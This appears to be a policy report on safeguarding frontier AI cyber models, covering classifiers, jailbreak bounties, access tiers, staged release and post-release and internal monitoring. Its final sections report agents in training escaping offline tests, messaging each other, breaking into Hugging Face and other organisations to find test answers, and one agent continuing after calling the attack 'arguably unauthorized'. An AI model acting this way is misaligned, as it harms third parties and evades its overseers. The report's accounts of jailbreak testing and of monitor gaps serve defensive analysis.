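At launch, Anthropic also didn't tell users when its safeguard against frontier AI development was acting. Attackers find a hidden safeguard harder to work around, so it can be narrower and affect fewer legitimate users. Anthropic reversed this decision within two days and apologised, in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It accepted that a visible safeguard would mean more false positives for a while. A visible safeguard seems the better choice, since people who don't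 know that their answer has been affected can't appeal or use another model.

### Account action afterwards

Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. This lets it look for attacks that no single request would reveal, and a developer that finds one can suspend the account behind it. Suspension cannot undo harm already done, and a banned user may return under another name. Keeping the records also reduces customers' privacy, and a mistaken suspension harms a user far more than one blocked request.

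Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, to discourage coordinated attacks on its classifiers. It charges for biology requests even when a classifier blocks them before the model has written anything. A biologist therefore pays when a classifier mistakenly blocks a legitimate request, though Anthropic says such mistakes are rarer in biology than in cybersecurity.

### Measuring how hard a safeguard is to break

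The strength of a safeguard depends on how much time, skill and money an attacker needs to get past it. Developers estimate this by hiring red-teamers, who try to break the safeguard, or by offering a bug bounty, a reward for anyone who succeeds. A technique that gets past safeguards is called a jailbreak. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on most or all dangerous requests in a subject.

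In a public bounty for Fable 5's cyber safeguards, people attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. By 5 June 2026, they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated at roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a single task, but they lacked some tools a real attacker would have. A private bounty on Fable 5 itself drew only 2,000 submissions, none successful.

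AISI's testers got further, finding a jailbreak within a few hours that worked on single questions about cyberattacks. In about two more days they extended it to parts of longer attacks, though they could not reliably complete one. Another partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and none worked. A developer has probably prepared best for known techniques, so AISI's result is more informative about what a skilled attacker could do.

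Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Several days is enough only if the company can notice a successful attack and repair the classifiers in about the same time.

Comparing safeguards is easier than predicting how long one will last. Anthropic had an AI model attack several Claude models on the same set of short cyber tasks. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of them, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. Fable 5's safeguards were clearly stronger against this attacker, although a better attacker might succeed against all three models.

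Successful attacks are often too rare to compare safeguards precisely. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one serious weakness in the newest system that Cunningham and colleagues tested. They had found 13 in the older design in 695,000 attempts. If the newest system were as weak as the older design, red-teamers would find an average of 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The newest system is probably stronger, but these numbers alone don't establish it. Results also depend on the testers' skill. On an intermediate version, experts found universal jailbreaks that the bounty's participants had missed.

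Developers should report a filter's strength together with its false-positive rate at the same setting, because a filter that blocked every request would be impossible to break. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more legitimate coding requests. According to Anthropic, the US government's testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

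The jailbreak had apparently given users little they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one working demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but if it is correct, the new classifier may have hindered programmers more than attackers.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on added ability. Such scores could help developers avoid restricting all users because of a minor jailbreak.

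### How many people a filter blocks for each misuser

Misuse is so rare that even the system Cunningham and colleagues measured would flag mostly legitimate requests. At its flag rate of 0.05%, it would flag 5,000 requests out of 10 million. If one request in 100,000 were malicious and the system caught all 100 of them, the other 4,900 flagged requests would be legitimate.

The burden also depends on which subjects the filter covers and who is exempt. Suppose a model has a million users, and 100 of them want to use it to make a biological weapon. Another 10,000 are professional biologists, and 90,000 ask biology questions about health or homework.

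A broad filter that blocks all biology stops 95 of the misusers but also blocks 100,000 legitimate users, a false-positive rate of about 10%. A narrow filter that covers only the research most useful for weapons stops 90 misusers and blocks the 10,000 biologists, plus 1,000 other people by mistake. The developer could also keep the narrow filter but vet biologists and exempt 8,000 of them, though one misuser would pass the vetting.

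| Filter | Misusers stopped | Legitimate users blocked | Legitimate users blocked per misuser stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 95 | 100,000 | About 1,050 |
| Narrow | 90 | 11,000 | About 120 |
| Narrow, with exemptions | 89 | 3,000 | About 34 |

The broad filter stops five more misusers than the narrow one but blocks 89,000 more legitimate users, or 17,800 for each extra misuser stopped. If each blocked user loses $10 worth of time, the broad filter is worthwhile only if stopping an extra misuser prevents more than $178,000 of harm.

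Blocking nearly all biology at Fable 5's launch could have been proportionate while Anthropic had no better filter, because someone with a one-in-a-million chance of starting an epidemic that costs $1 trillion represents $1 million of expected harm. The block became harder to defend once Anthropic had a better filter. A filter this broad would be hard to justify against ordinary cybercrime, since few petty criminals would do $1 million of damage.

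Exemptions help the people who lose most from the filter. If the narrow filter costs each professional biologist $1,000 in lost work, exempting 8,000 biologists saves $8 million. The exemptions are worthwhile unless the misuser who passes the vetting would do more than $8 million of expected harm. That is possible, since somebody who can pass for a biologist is probably more dangerous than most misusers. A developer can reduce the risk by exempting people only from the filters that hinder their work. Anthropic planned to do this in its biology program, removing the biology and chemistry filters for approved researchers but keeping the cyber filters.

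### Protecting the weights

These safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without account checks or classifiers. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but a thief could remove them with further training. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, stealing the public model would give a thief the restricted one too.

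Developers try to prevent theft of model weights by limiting which employees and programs can access them. Anthropic recommends central control of outside applications and software updates to guard against opportunistic thieves. It recommends roughly the same RAND security level for its higher biological threshold as for automated research.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of that threshold, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. It also conceded that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of using the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It had not concluded that such states were making this a priority.

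Fable 5's filters therefore protect mainly against people who can't steal its weights. That includes almost all potential misusers, but a state with a weapons program could do far more with the model than an amateur. Stricter filters would hinder biologists without stopping a state that had stolen the weights. Once the filters work well against ordinary users, a developer might prevent more harm by spending its next million dollars on security, even though tighter security slows its own researchers.

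The developer of an open-weight model can't enforce any of these layers on someone who downloads the weights. It can screen people who use the model on its own website and supply a classifier for other companies to run, but anyone who downloads the model can leave the classifier out. A licence can forbid misuse, but the developer has no account to close if someone breaks the terms, and it can't force anyone to install a fix.

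Changes to the model itself are included in any copy of its weights. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data or try to make the model unlearn it later. The Frontier Model Forum warns that removing everything with a possible harmful use would make a model much less useful in medicine and security. Users can also put missing knowledge back by including it in a request or training the model further. Before publishing the weights, a developer should therefore test what the model could do if a capable attacker removed its safeguards and trained it for a harmful task.

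## Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to successively wider groups and decides before each step whether to continue. The developer gathers evidence about harm at each step while only a few people could cause it, and defenders get time to prepare.

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news and spam. In February it published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger ones in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduates of Brown University had published their own copy of the full model. OpenAI was publishing the weights, so it couldn't choose who got each version and had to stage the release by size.

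### Why a head start helps defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats cybersecurity as a race over each software flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a fix, then wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Once the fix is out, the attacker can also work backwards from it to an exploit.

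Suppose each side tries one step per round. Each attempt has a 20% chance of success with an old model and a 50% chance with a new one. Shipping a finished fix always takes one round.

| Who has the new model | Average rounds until the defender ships a fix | Average rounds until the attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16 | 10 |
| Both sides | 7 | 4 |
| Only the defender | 7 | 10 |

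If both sides get the new model, the attacker still tends to finish first. The defender usually needs a better model than the attacker's to win. Landolt and colleagues find that, in the full version of their game, giving both sides the same model doesn't help the defender and can make things worse, while giving the defender early access reduces the damage. The developer should end the defender's head start when further delay would do more harm than good.

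This result depends on the assumption that the defender's work takes longer, which is reasonable for most software. The success rates are less reliable, because they came from a panel of language models. The head start lasts only until attackers can get an equally good model from someone else.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it.

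Project Glasswing gave the model to organisations that could fix such flaws. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software got access. They could use the model to scan their own software and open-source code, and to run simulated attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It also planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before relying on them for one this capable.

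In a follow-up also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported on 22 May that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Fixing open-source software went much more slowly, since volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14%. Most of the reports were recent, and serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

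According to Anthropic's public dashboard, the company had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities by 2 November, found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. It knew of fixes for 629, or 12%. Even if maintainers made all of those fixes since April, they fixed about 90 a month, and the remaining 4,458 would take about four years at that pace. Some of those reports are probably false alarms, because Anthropic sent more than half of the 5,087 without an independent check. Even so, fixing flaws is now clearly slower than finding them.

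On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and described its safeguards as "robust enough for a general release".

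Anthropic did not explain in either announcement what changed that week. The tests of Fable 5's filters were encouraging, but AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak after a short attempt. Anthropic may have been finishing its tests when it wrote the first announcement. The second announcement would have been easier to trust if the company had stated in April which results would justify a public release.

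### Did Glasswing prevent attacks?

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the large American firms that had early access with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic doesn't serve. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the others, and took no longer to fix the flaws reported to them.

Mosk found no sign that a surge in newly disclosed flaws led to more attacks, which some had feared because public disclosure can also help attackers. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell from 1.4% by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms.

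The number of exploited flaws did not change. If disclosures rise two and a half times and attackers exploit as many flaws as before, the exploited share falls by 60% even if the disclosures prevented no attacks. The study is therefore good evidence that the extra disclosures did little harm, but weaker evidence that Glasswing stopped attacks, because attackers might never have found the extra flaws. Some of the benefit could also come later, and the study doesn't measure whether users installed the fixes.

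### Whether the restriction was proportionate

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on several cyber tests and went on public sale later in April without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces part of the disagreement to two versions of Mythos Preview. An early version was close to GPT-5.5, but the one Glasswing partners received was much stronger.

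Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of them about building exploits, into a single scale. On this scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also brought a surge in spending, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms overall and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

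This pattern makes the restriction look more proportionate. Attackers need exploits, whereas defenders can often fix a flaw without building one. If Mythos Preview's biggest advance was in exploits, withholding it hindered attackers more than defenders, who could still search for flaws with public models. Defenders outside the program still lost some help, because a working exploit quickly confirms that a flaw is real.

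The same finding makes Glasswing look less remarkable. If much of the increase came from spending, Anthropic could have achieved part of it by giving away credits for its public models, without choosing a small group of favoured organisations.

The size of the lead also suggests how long the restriction could be useful. Epoch AI estimates that ordinary progress would have brought other models to the same level around November 2026, with a range of July 2026 to May 2027. Anthropic kept models of this class from the public for nine weeks and then released one with filters, so it is unlikely to have waited too long. A real jump in a dangerous ability justified its initial caution.

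It is harder to say whether nine weeks was long enough. Less than three weeks before Fable 5's release, maintainers had fixed only about one in seven of the serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. The defenders had not caught up, so the public release was safe only if the filters worked.

### Designing access tiers

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced cyber abilities. No company can negotiate access privately with that many users, so developers have started to divide access into tiers with published requirements.

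OpenAI adopted this approach early. In April, it added tiers to its Trusted Access for Cyber program that give more powerful tools to users who prove more about themselves, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that it later added two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red, which also covers offensive work.

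Anthropic has had three tiers since October, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | User limit | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks and building exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
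| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The three tiers use the same models with different filters. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government identity document and a description of the work. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access must also show a record of real security work, such as a recognised accreditation. Every tier bans extortion and the mass destruction of data.

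The higher tiers also require stronger protection against account theft, because a stolen account at those tiers is more dangerous. Organisations must run background checks on staff and control the devices those staff use. But applicants confirm many of these measures themselves, and a company with poor security may not know its weaknesses. Occasional inspections would make the requirements more reliable, though they would slow approvals.

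In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that public bodies, rather than developers, assign all AI systems to tiers. Simple models for education would be open to everyone. Users of more capable models for research and development would face registration and identity checks as the models' abilities rise. Only vetted organisations could use models at or near the frontier, and only for approved purposes.

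A model would get a score from 1 to 3 on each of four criteria: its capability, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences could be in its field, and a combination of its purpose and safety record. The highest score would decide its tier. A mediocre model that could acquire resources and start other agents by itself would therefore belong in the top tier.

Taking the highest score prevents a good result on one criterion from hiding a danger on another. But under this rule, strong safeguards could never move a frontier model to a lower tier. So Fable 5.2 would be available only to vetted organisations, even though millions of people could use it harmlessly for writing or accounting. Varying the filters for each group of users, as Anthropic does, is more proportionate, provided the filters work.

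Toh and Jain have a better case for public control of the tiers. A developer earns money from each customer it admits, while an outside body could apply the same criteria to every company. That body would need to update its criteria quickly, or last year's frontier models would stay restricted after their abilities had become common.

### When to move to the next tier

A medical pilot in Utah shows one way to loosen oversight step by step. Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to prescribe acne treatments there without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500. After that, the physician checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short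 list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm from a mistake.

If the physician finds no serious error in 100 cases, the true rate of serious errors is probably below about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 cases without one, it is probably below about 0.6%. The count should start again after a serious error or a major change to the system.

Counting works less well for rare disasters. To show that fewer than one case in 100,000 leads to serious misuse, a developer would need about 300,000 cases with no serious misuse, and somebody would have to check them all. The count might also never finish if it restarted with each new model, since Anthropic released three successors to Mythos Preview between June and November.

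The first users of a restricted model may also differ greatly from later ones. If none of Glasswing's first 50 or so organisations misused the model, Anthropic would learn very little about what the public would do, because those organisations were companies like Apple and the public includes criminal gangs. Glasswing could provide good evidence about the model's abilities and how quickly defenders fix flaws, but Anthropic had to learn about misuse from people who were trying to break its filters.

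A developer could therefore set separate conditions for safeguards and for defence. For example, it might move a model with strong cyber abilities to the next tier once skilled testers had spent 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak and maintainers had fixed 80% of the serious flaws reported to them. The second condition would need a time limit, because slow maintainers could otherwise delay the release for years while rivals released similar models. The developer might wait at most six months, or until a comparable model was public.

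Anthropic's stated condition covered only safeguards. That may be enough if the safeguards are very strong, but a condition about fixing flaws would have given the company a reason to spend more on helping maintainers. Anthropic expects to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them, so it could reasonably judge its next release against that goal.

The developer should move a model back a tier if, for example, a jailbreak works on many tasks and the developer can't quickly block it, or a better scaffold makes the model much more capable than the original tests indicated. Closing the account may be enough if one vetted user misuses the model, but if several impostors pass the same identity check, the developer should tighten the check for everyone in that tier.

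A developer should require less evidence to restrict access to a model than to expand it, because it can restore access within days but can't undo a successful attack. Restrictions still disrupt customers who have built products on the model, as happened when US export controls temporarily took Fable 5 offline, so temporarily broadening a filter is usually better than withdrawing the whole model.

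### An advantage for the first users

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies with access could build products that their competitors couldn't match. Selective access also lets developers earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly, which gives them a reason to choose partners that pay well.

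Many independent researchers earn rewards for finding and reporting flaws in other companies' software. According to Mosk, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' software.

That shift probably helped some firms without access. The public also benefits when Microsoft or Apple fixes its software, because billions of people use it. But those fixes don't repair flaws in a hospital's own systems, and Ball and Frazier (2026) warn in *Kicking the Tires* that small businesses, nonprofits and local governments often lack the skills and resources to prepare.

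A developer can reduce the unfairness by choosing the first users by how many people their software protects, publishing the criteria and widening access quickly. Anthropic's Defense Access tier, for instance, is open to individual researchers, whom Glasswing excluded. An independent body could also choose the participants, and Anthropic suggested that one might eventually run projects like Glasswing. None of this helps firms in China, which can't get access at any tier, even though people elsewhere use their products.

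### Rivals that catch up

ARI, an American policy group, called Anthropic's decision responsible but pointed out that it was voluntary. Little would compel the next developer of a similar model to show the same restraint. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. By November, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox from published fixes.

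If the restriction lasts only a few months, defenders have to use the time well. Mozilla used it to find and fix its 271 flaws before any model of this class was public, so attackers can no longer exploit those flaws against anyone who has updated Firefox, however good their models become. The head start has achieved much less against the thousands of open-source flaws that remain unfixed. Paying more people to check reports and write fixes would probably have added more protection than another month of restricted access.

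A developer also can't extend the head start indefinitely by itself, so it should plan from the beginning to end the restriction once attackers can use a similar model without filters.

### When a release can't be reversed

Staged release works best when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because once people download the weights, the developer can't recall them or enforce its safeguards. Toh and Jain note that researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Users can also combine models, connect them to new tools and share the results, so a developer that tests the original learns little about what modified copies can do.

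With open weights, a hospital can run a model without sending patient records to another company, researchers can examine how the model works, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt it to their needs. Customers also depend less on a few large developers. For a model well below the frontier, these benefits can easily outweigh the risk.

A developer can stage an open-weight release by first offering the model through its own website, then giving the weights to selected researchers, and finally publishing them. The early steps would show what the model can do and give defenders some time to prepare. They would reveal less about what people might do with modified copies, and a researcher could leak the weights. Publishing the weights can't be undone, so that step needs the strongest evidence of safety.

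Toh and Jain concede that weights will leak and that some developers will publish them regardless, so restrictions make dangerous open-weight models rarer but don't eliminate them. A delay is still useful if people use it to fix software. The first developer to publish weights at a new level of ability should face the strictest test, because publishing them makes that ability permanently available to everyone.

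## Monitoring after release and inside the developer

A developer tests a model with the tools, prompts and computing power available at the time. Even if the model never changes after release, people find ways to get more out of it, and the test results start to understate what it can do. Developers therefore need to keep monitoring how people use their released models, as well as their own use of unreleased ones.

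### Why test results go stale

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three main kinds of "non-model gains", meaning improvements that don't come from training a better model.

An inference gain comes from using more computing power on each answer, for example by letting the model reason for longer or make several attempts. With one such technique, the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B performed about as well as larger models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2, another open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. An attacker who can't get past the filters on a leading model might therefore get similar help from a weaker model without filters.

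A systems gain comes from better software around the model, such as tools, scaffolds or several copies working together. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first system of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for a spying campaign. Building a scaffold costs far less than training a model, and anyone can copy one once its design is public.

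An asset gain comes from data, expertise or equipment that the developer's testers didn't have, such as classified research or a government's list of undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. The effect of a secret asset is hard to estimate, but few organisations have one, so these gains mainly affect what states could do.

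One objection is that the underlying model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, but reply that more people can reach a dangerous level of ability even if the most capable systems do not improve. This is a good reply for ordinary crime, where the number of attackers matters a great deal, but a weaker one for the most sophisticated attacks, which may still need the best model.

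### What should trigger a new test

Retesting a model for every product built on it would waste effort, since most of these products add little to its abilities. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public leaderboards, code-sharing sites and social media for new techniques, and reassess released models when one appears. They also suggest assessing what an attacker with given resources could achieve in a given time, because a model's maximum capabilities have become too hard to measure.

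Inference gains are the easiest to predict, because performance often rises fairly regularly with computing power. A developer could test a model at several budgets and work out when attackers will be able to afford the higher ones. Suppose a model can complete an attack with $8,000 of computing but not with $1,000. If the price of computing halved every six months, the $8,000 of computing would cost $1,000 after 18 months, and the developer could prepare stronger safeguards before then.

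Systems gains are less predictable, so the developer needs to let events trigger its testing. It could rerun a few important tests whenever a public scaffold clearly outperforms its own. For asset gains, a good time to test is before an organisation connects the model to sensitive data or equipment, though a government may not share the results.

These tests are most useful for models the developer still controls. If a test shows that a model on the developer's own servers has crossed a threshold, the developer can tighten its filters the same day. For an open-weight model, the developer can only warn people and help them defend themselves.

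### Monitoring public use

Monitoring usually starts with a record of each request, the account that made it, the model's answer and the tools the model used. Later checks, unlike real-time filters, look across many exchanges, because an attacker can split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless, or spread them over several accounts.

Automated systems score each pattern, and specialists in areas such as cybercrime or biology review the most suspicious cases. They may find a legitimate explanation, warn the user, restrict or close the account, or contact victims and the police. Their findings can also improve the filters. The review has to be quick, because closing an account a month after an attack does little to help the victim.

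A cloud provider, which rents out computing power and often runs models for its customers, can see some activity that a developer can't. Goemans and colleagues describe a system that would keep and inspect a customer's logs only after a precise automated check had found signs of a particular kind of misuse. The provider could also look for unusual surges in computing use, although it is unclear whether misuse would look different from ordinary heavy use. Goemans and colleagues think these methods are most promising in combination.

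Suppose a provider has a million customers, 100 of whom are planning attacks. A content check flags 90 of the attackers and 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent customers. A computing check flags half of the attackers and 2% of innocent customers. If the two checks are independent and staff read logs only when both raise a flag, they will read the logs of about 200 innocent customers and 45 attackers. This spares almost all of the 10,000 innocent customers from having their logs read, but it misses half of the attackers the content check flagged. That trade-off might be acceptable for fraud but not for biological weapons.

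Some business customers, such as hospitals and law firms, want the developer to keep none of their data. Filters can still block these customers' requests, but the developer can't search for patterns over several weeks or reconstruct an attack afterwards. The developer could keep only flagged exchanges, or keep a count of flags without the text. It could also require customers to store their own logs and hand them over after a serious incident, though a customer responsible for the attack would be unlikely to cooperate.

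Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 applies to these customers too. That seems proportionate for a company's most capable model, as long as customers with very sensitive data can use a weaker model without it.

Customers who rent hardware and run a model themselves are even harder to monitor. Confidential computing, which processes data without exposing it to the provider, might eventually allow automated checks on their work. Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring at the required scale would be legally or commercially viable.

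### Inside the developer

A company can use a model for months before anyone outside learns that it exists. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, pointed out that the British and American government institutes assessed models only before public release. At the time, the institutes had no way to track the models companies were using internally.

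Developers have good reasons to watch internal use more closely than public use. Internal models are often newer and less well understood, and staff may run them with fewer restrictions. They can also have access to training code and safety research. Anthropic warns in its scaling policy that an AI system widely used inside an AI company could manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence the company uses to judge their safety. A model that answers questions from the public has far fewer opportunities to do this.

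Clymer and colleagues, who drew on a two-day workshop with 20 experts, want developers to be able to detect when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) misuse large amounts of computing power, for instance by starting a training run that nobody approved. They want this monitoring in place by the time a company would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. They also want it to work against agents that try to evade it, unless the company has strong evidence that it can trust its agents.

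A developer can monitor internal use much more thoroughly than public use without reading customers' private data. It has at most thousands of employees, compared with millions of users, and it already owns the records of its employees' work. The public does, however, include far more people with bad intentions than a company's staff.

Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development, aiming for what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. AI would search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and training methods or data that conflict with the public document describing how Claude should behave. The company describes such plans as public goals on which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments.

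Even if the plan works, staff who think their employer is reading everything may be less willing to discuss a safety concern, so somebody other than their managers should control access to the logs. The AI that searches the logs could also share the faults of the AI it is checking.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was already monitoring its internal coding agents by the summer of 2026. But it had paid much less attention to its tests of new models, and this turned out to be a serious gap. It watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally had automated systems check only a sample of the records afterwards.

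### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May 2026, AI agents in training at OpenAI found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work offline and alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team saw some of this activity in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it didn't know about the messages or how much they mattered. Their team repaired the affected system and let cybersecurity tests resume, and by 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again.

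Some of these agents were stuck on a very hard hacking test and looked for the answers on other companies' systems. From 11 July they ran commands on the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and obtained some private data and passwords to internal systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

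Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that it used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai for its defence. An alert about unusual activity at OpenAI came only on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and made this public on 21 July. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the public might not have heard of it without the break-in.

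OpenAI had enough information to act sooner. Its staff had seen warning signs about seven weeks before the alert, and the agents had written openly about what they were doing. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. The warning signs didn't reach the people who could have stopped the tests, and better detection software alone wouldn't solve that problem.

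The test also gave the agents a reason to cheat. Before the incident, 198 of its 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Removing tasks that may be impossible, or giving agents an acceptable way to give up, would take very little effort compared with watching every action.

### Other incidents that summer

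OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The testing company Irregular had built the test environments, which were supposed to be offline but had internet access by mistake. Anthropic could initially reach two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the break-in.

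In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model read, wrote and did. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious, though a Claude model might overlook the same things as the Claude model it is reviewing.

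AISI also had an incident in tests where it had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI found 19 events in which models went beyond what AISI had authorised. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. Anthropic has confirmed that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in AISI's tests.

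| Test | When the activity began | How someone noticed | Time until the tester or developer noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests | Break-in at Hugging Face from 11 July | OpenAI security alert on 19 July, after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion | 8 days |
| Irregular's tests of Claude | January, for the earliest incident | Anthropic searched old records in July and August | Up to about 7 months |
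| AISI's tests | Test started on 25 July | AISI's monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July | Up to 3 days |
| Irregular's tests of OpenAI models | Not disclosed | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | Not disclosed |

Only AISI's tests had internet access on purpose. AISI noticed the problem fastest and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. Irregular and Anthropic believed their tests were offline, so they had less reason to watch them. The level of monitoring should therefore depend on what a model could do if the barriers around it failed, not on how safe the barriers look.

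Checking a sample is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs. If it had reviewed a random 5% of runs, it would have had about a 30% chance of seeing at least one of them. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents don't help with incidents that nobody has found.

Both companies made large changes. OpenAI locked away the prototype, delayed some frontier training, isolated its test environments more strictly and devoted much more computing power to monitoring. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. Outside testers must now check that each test is sealed and its tasks are solvable, and they must tell the model what it may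 and may not do.

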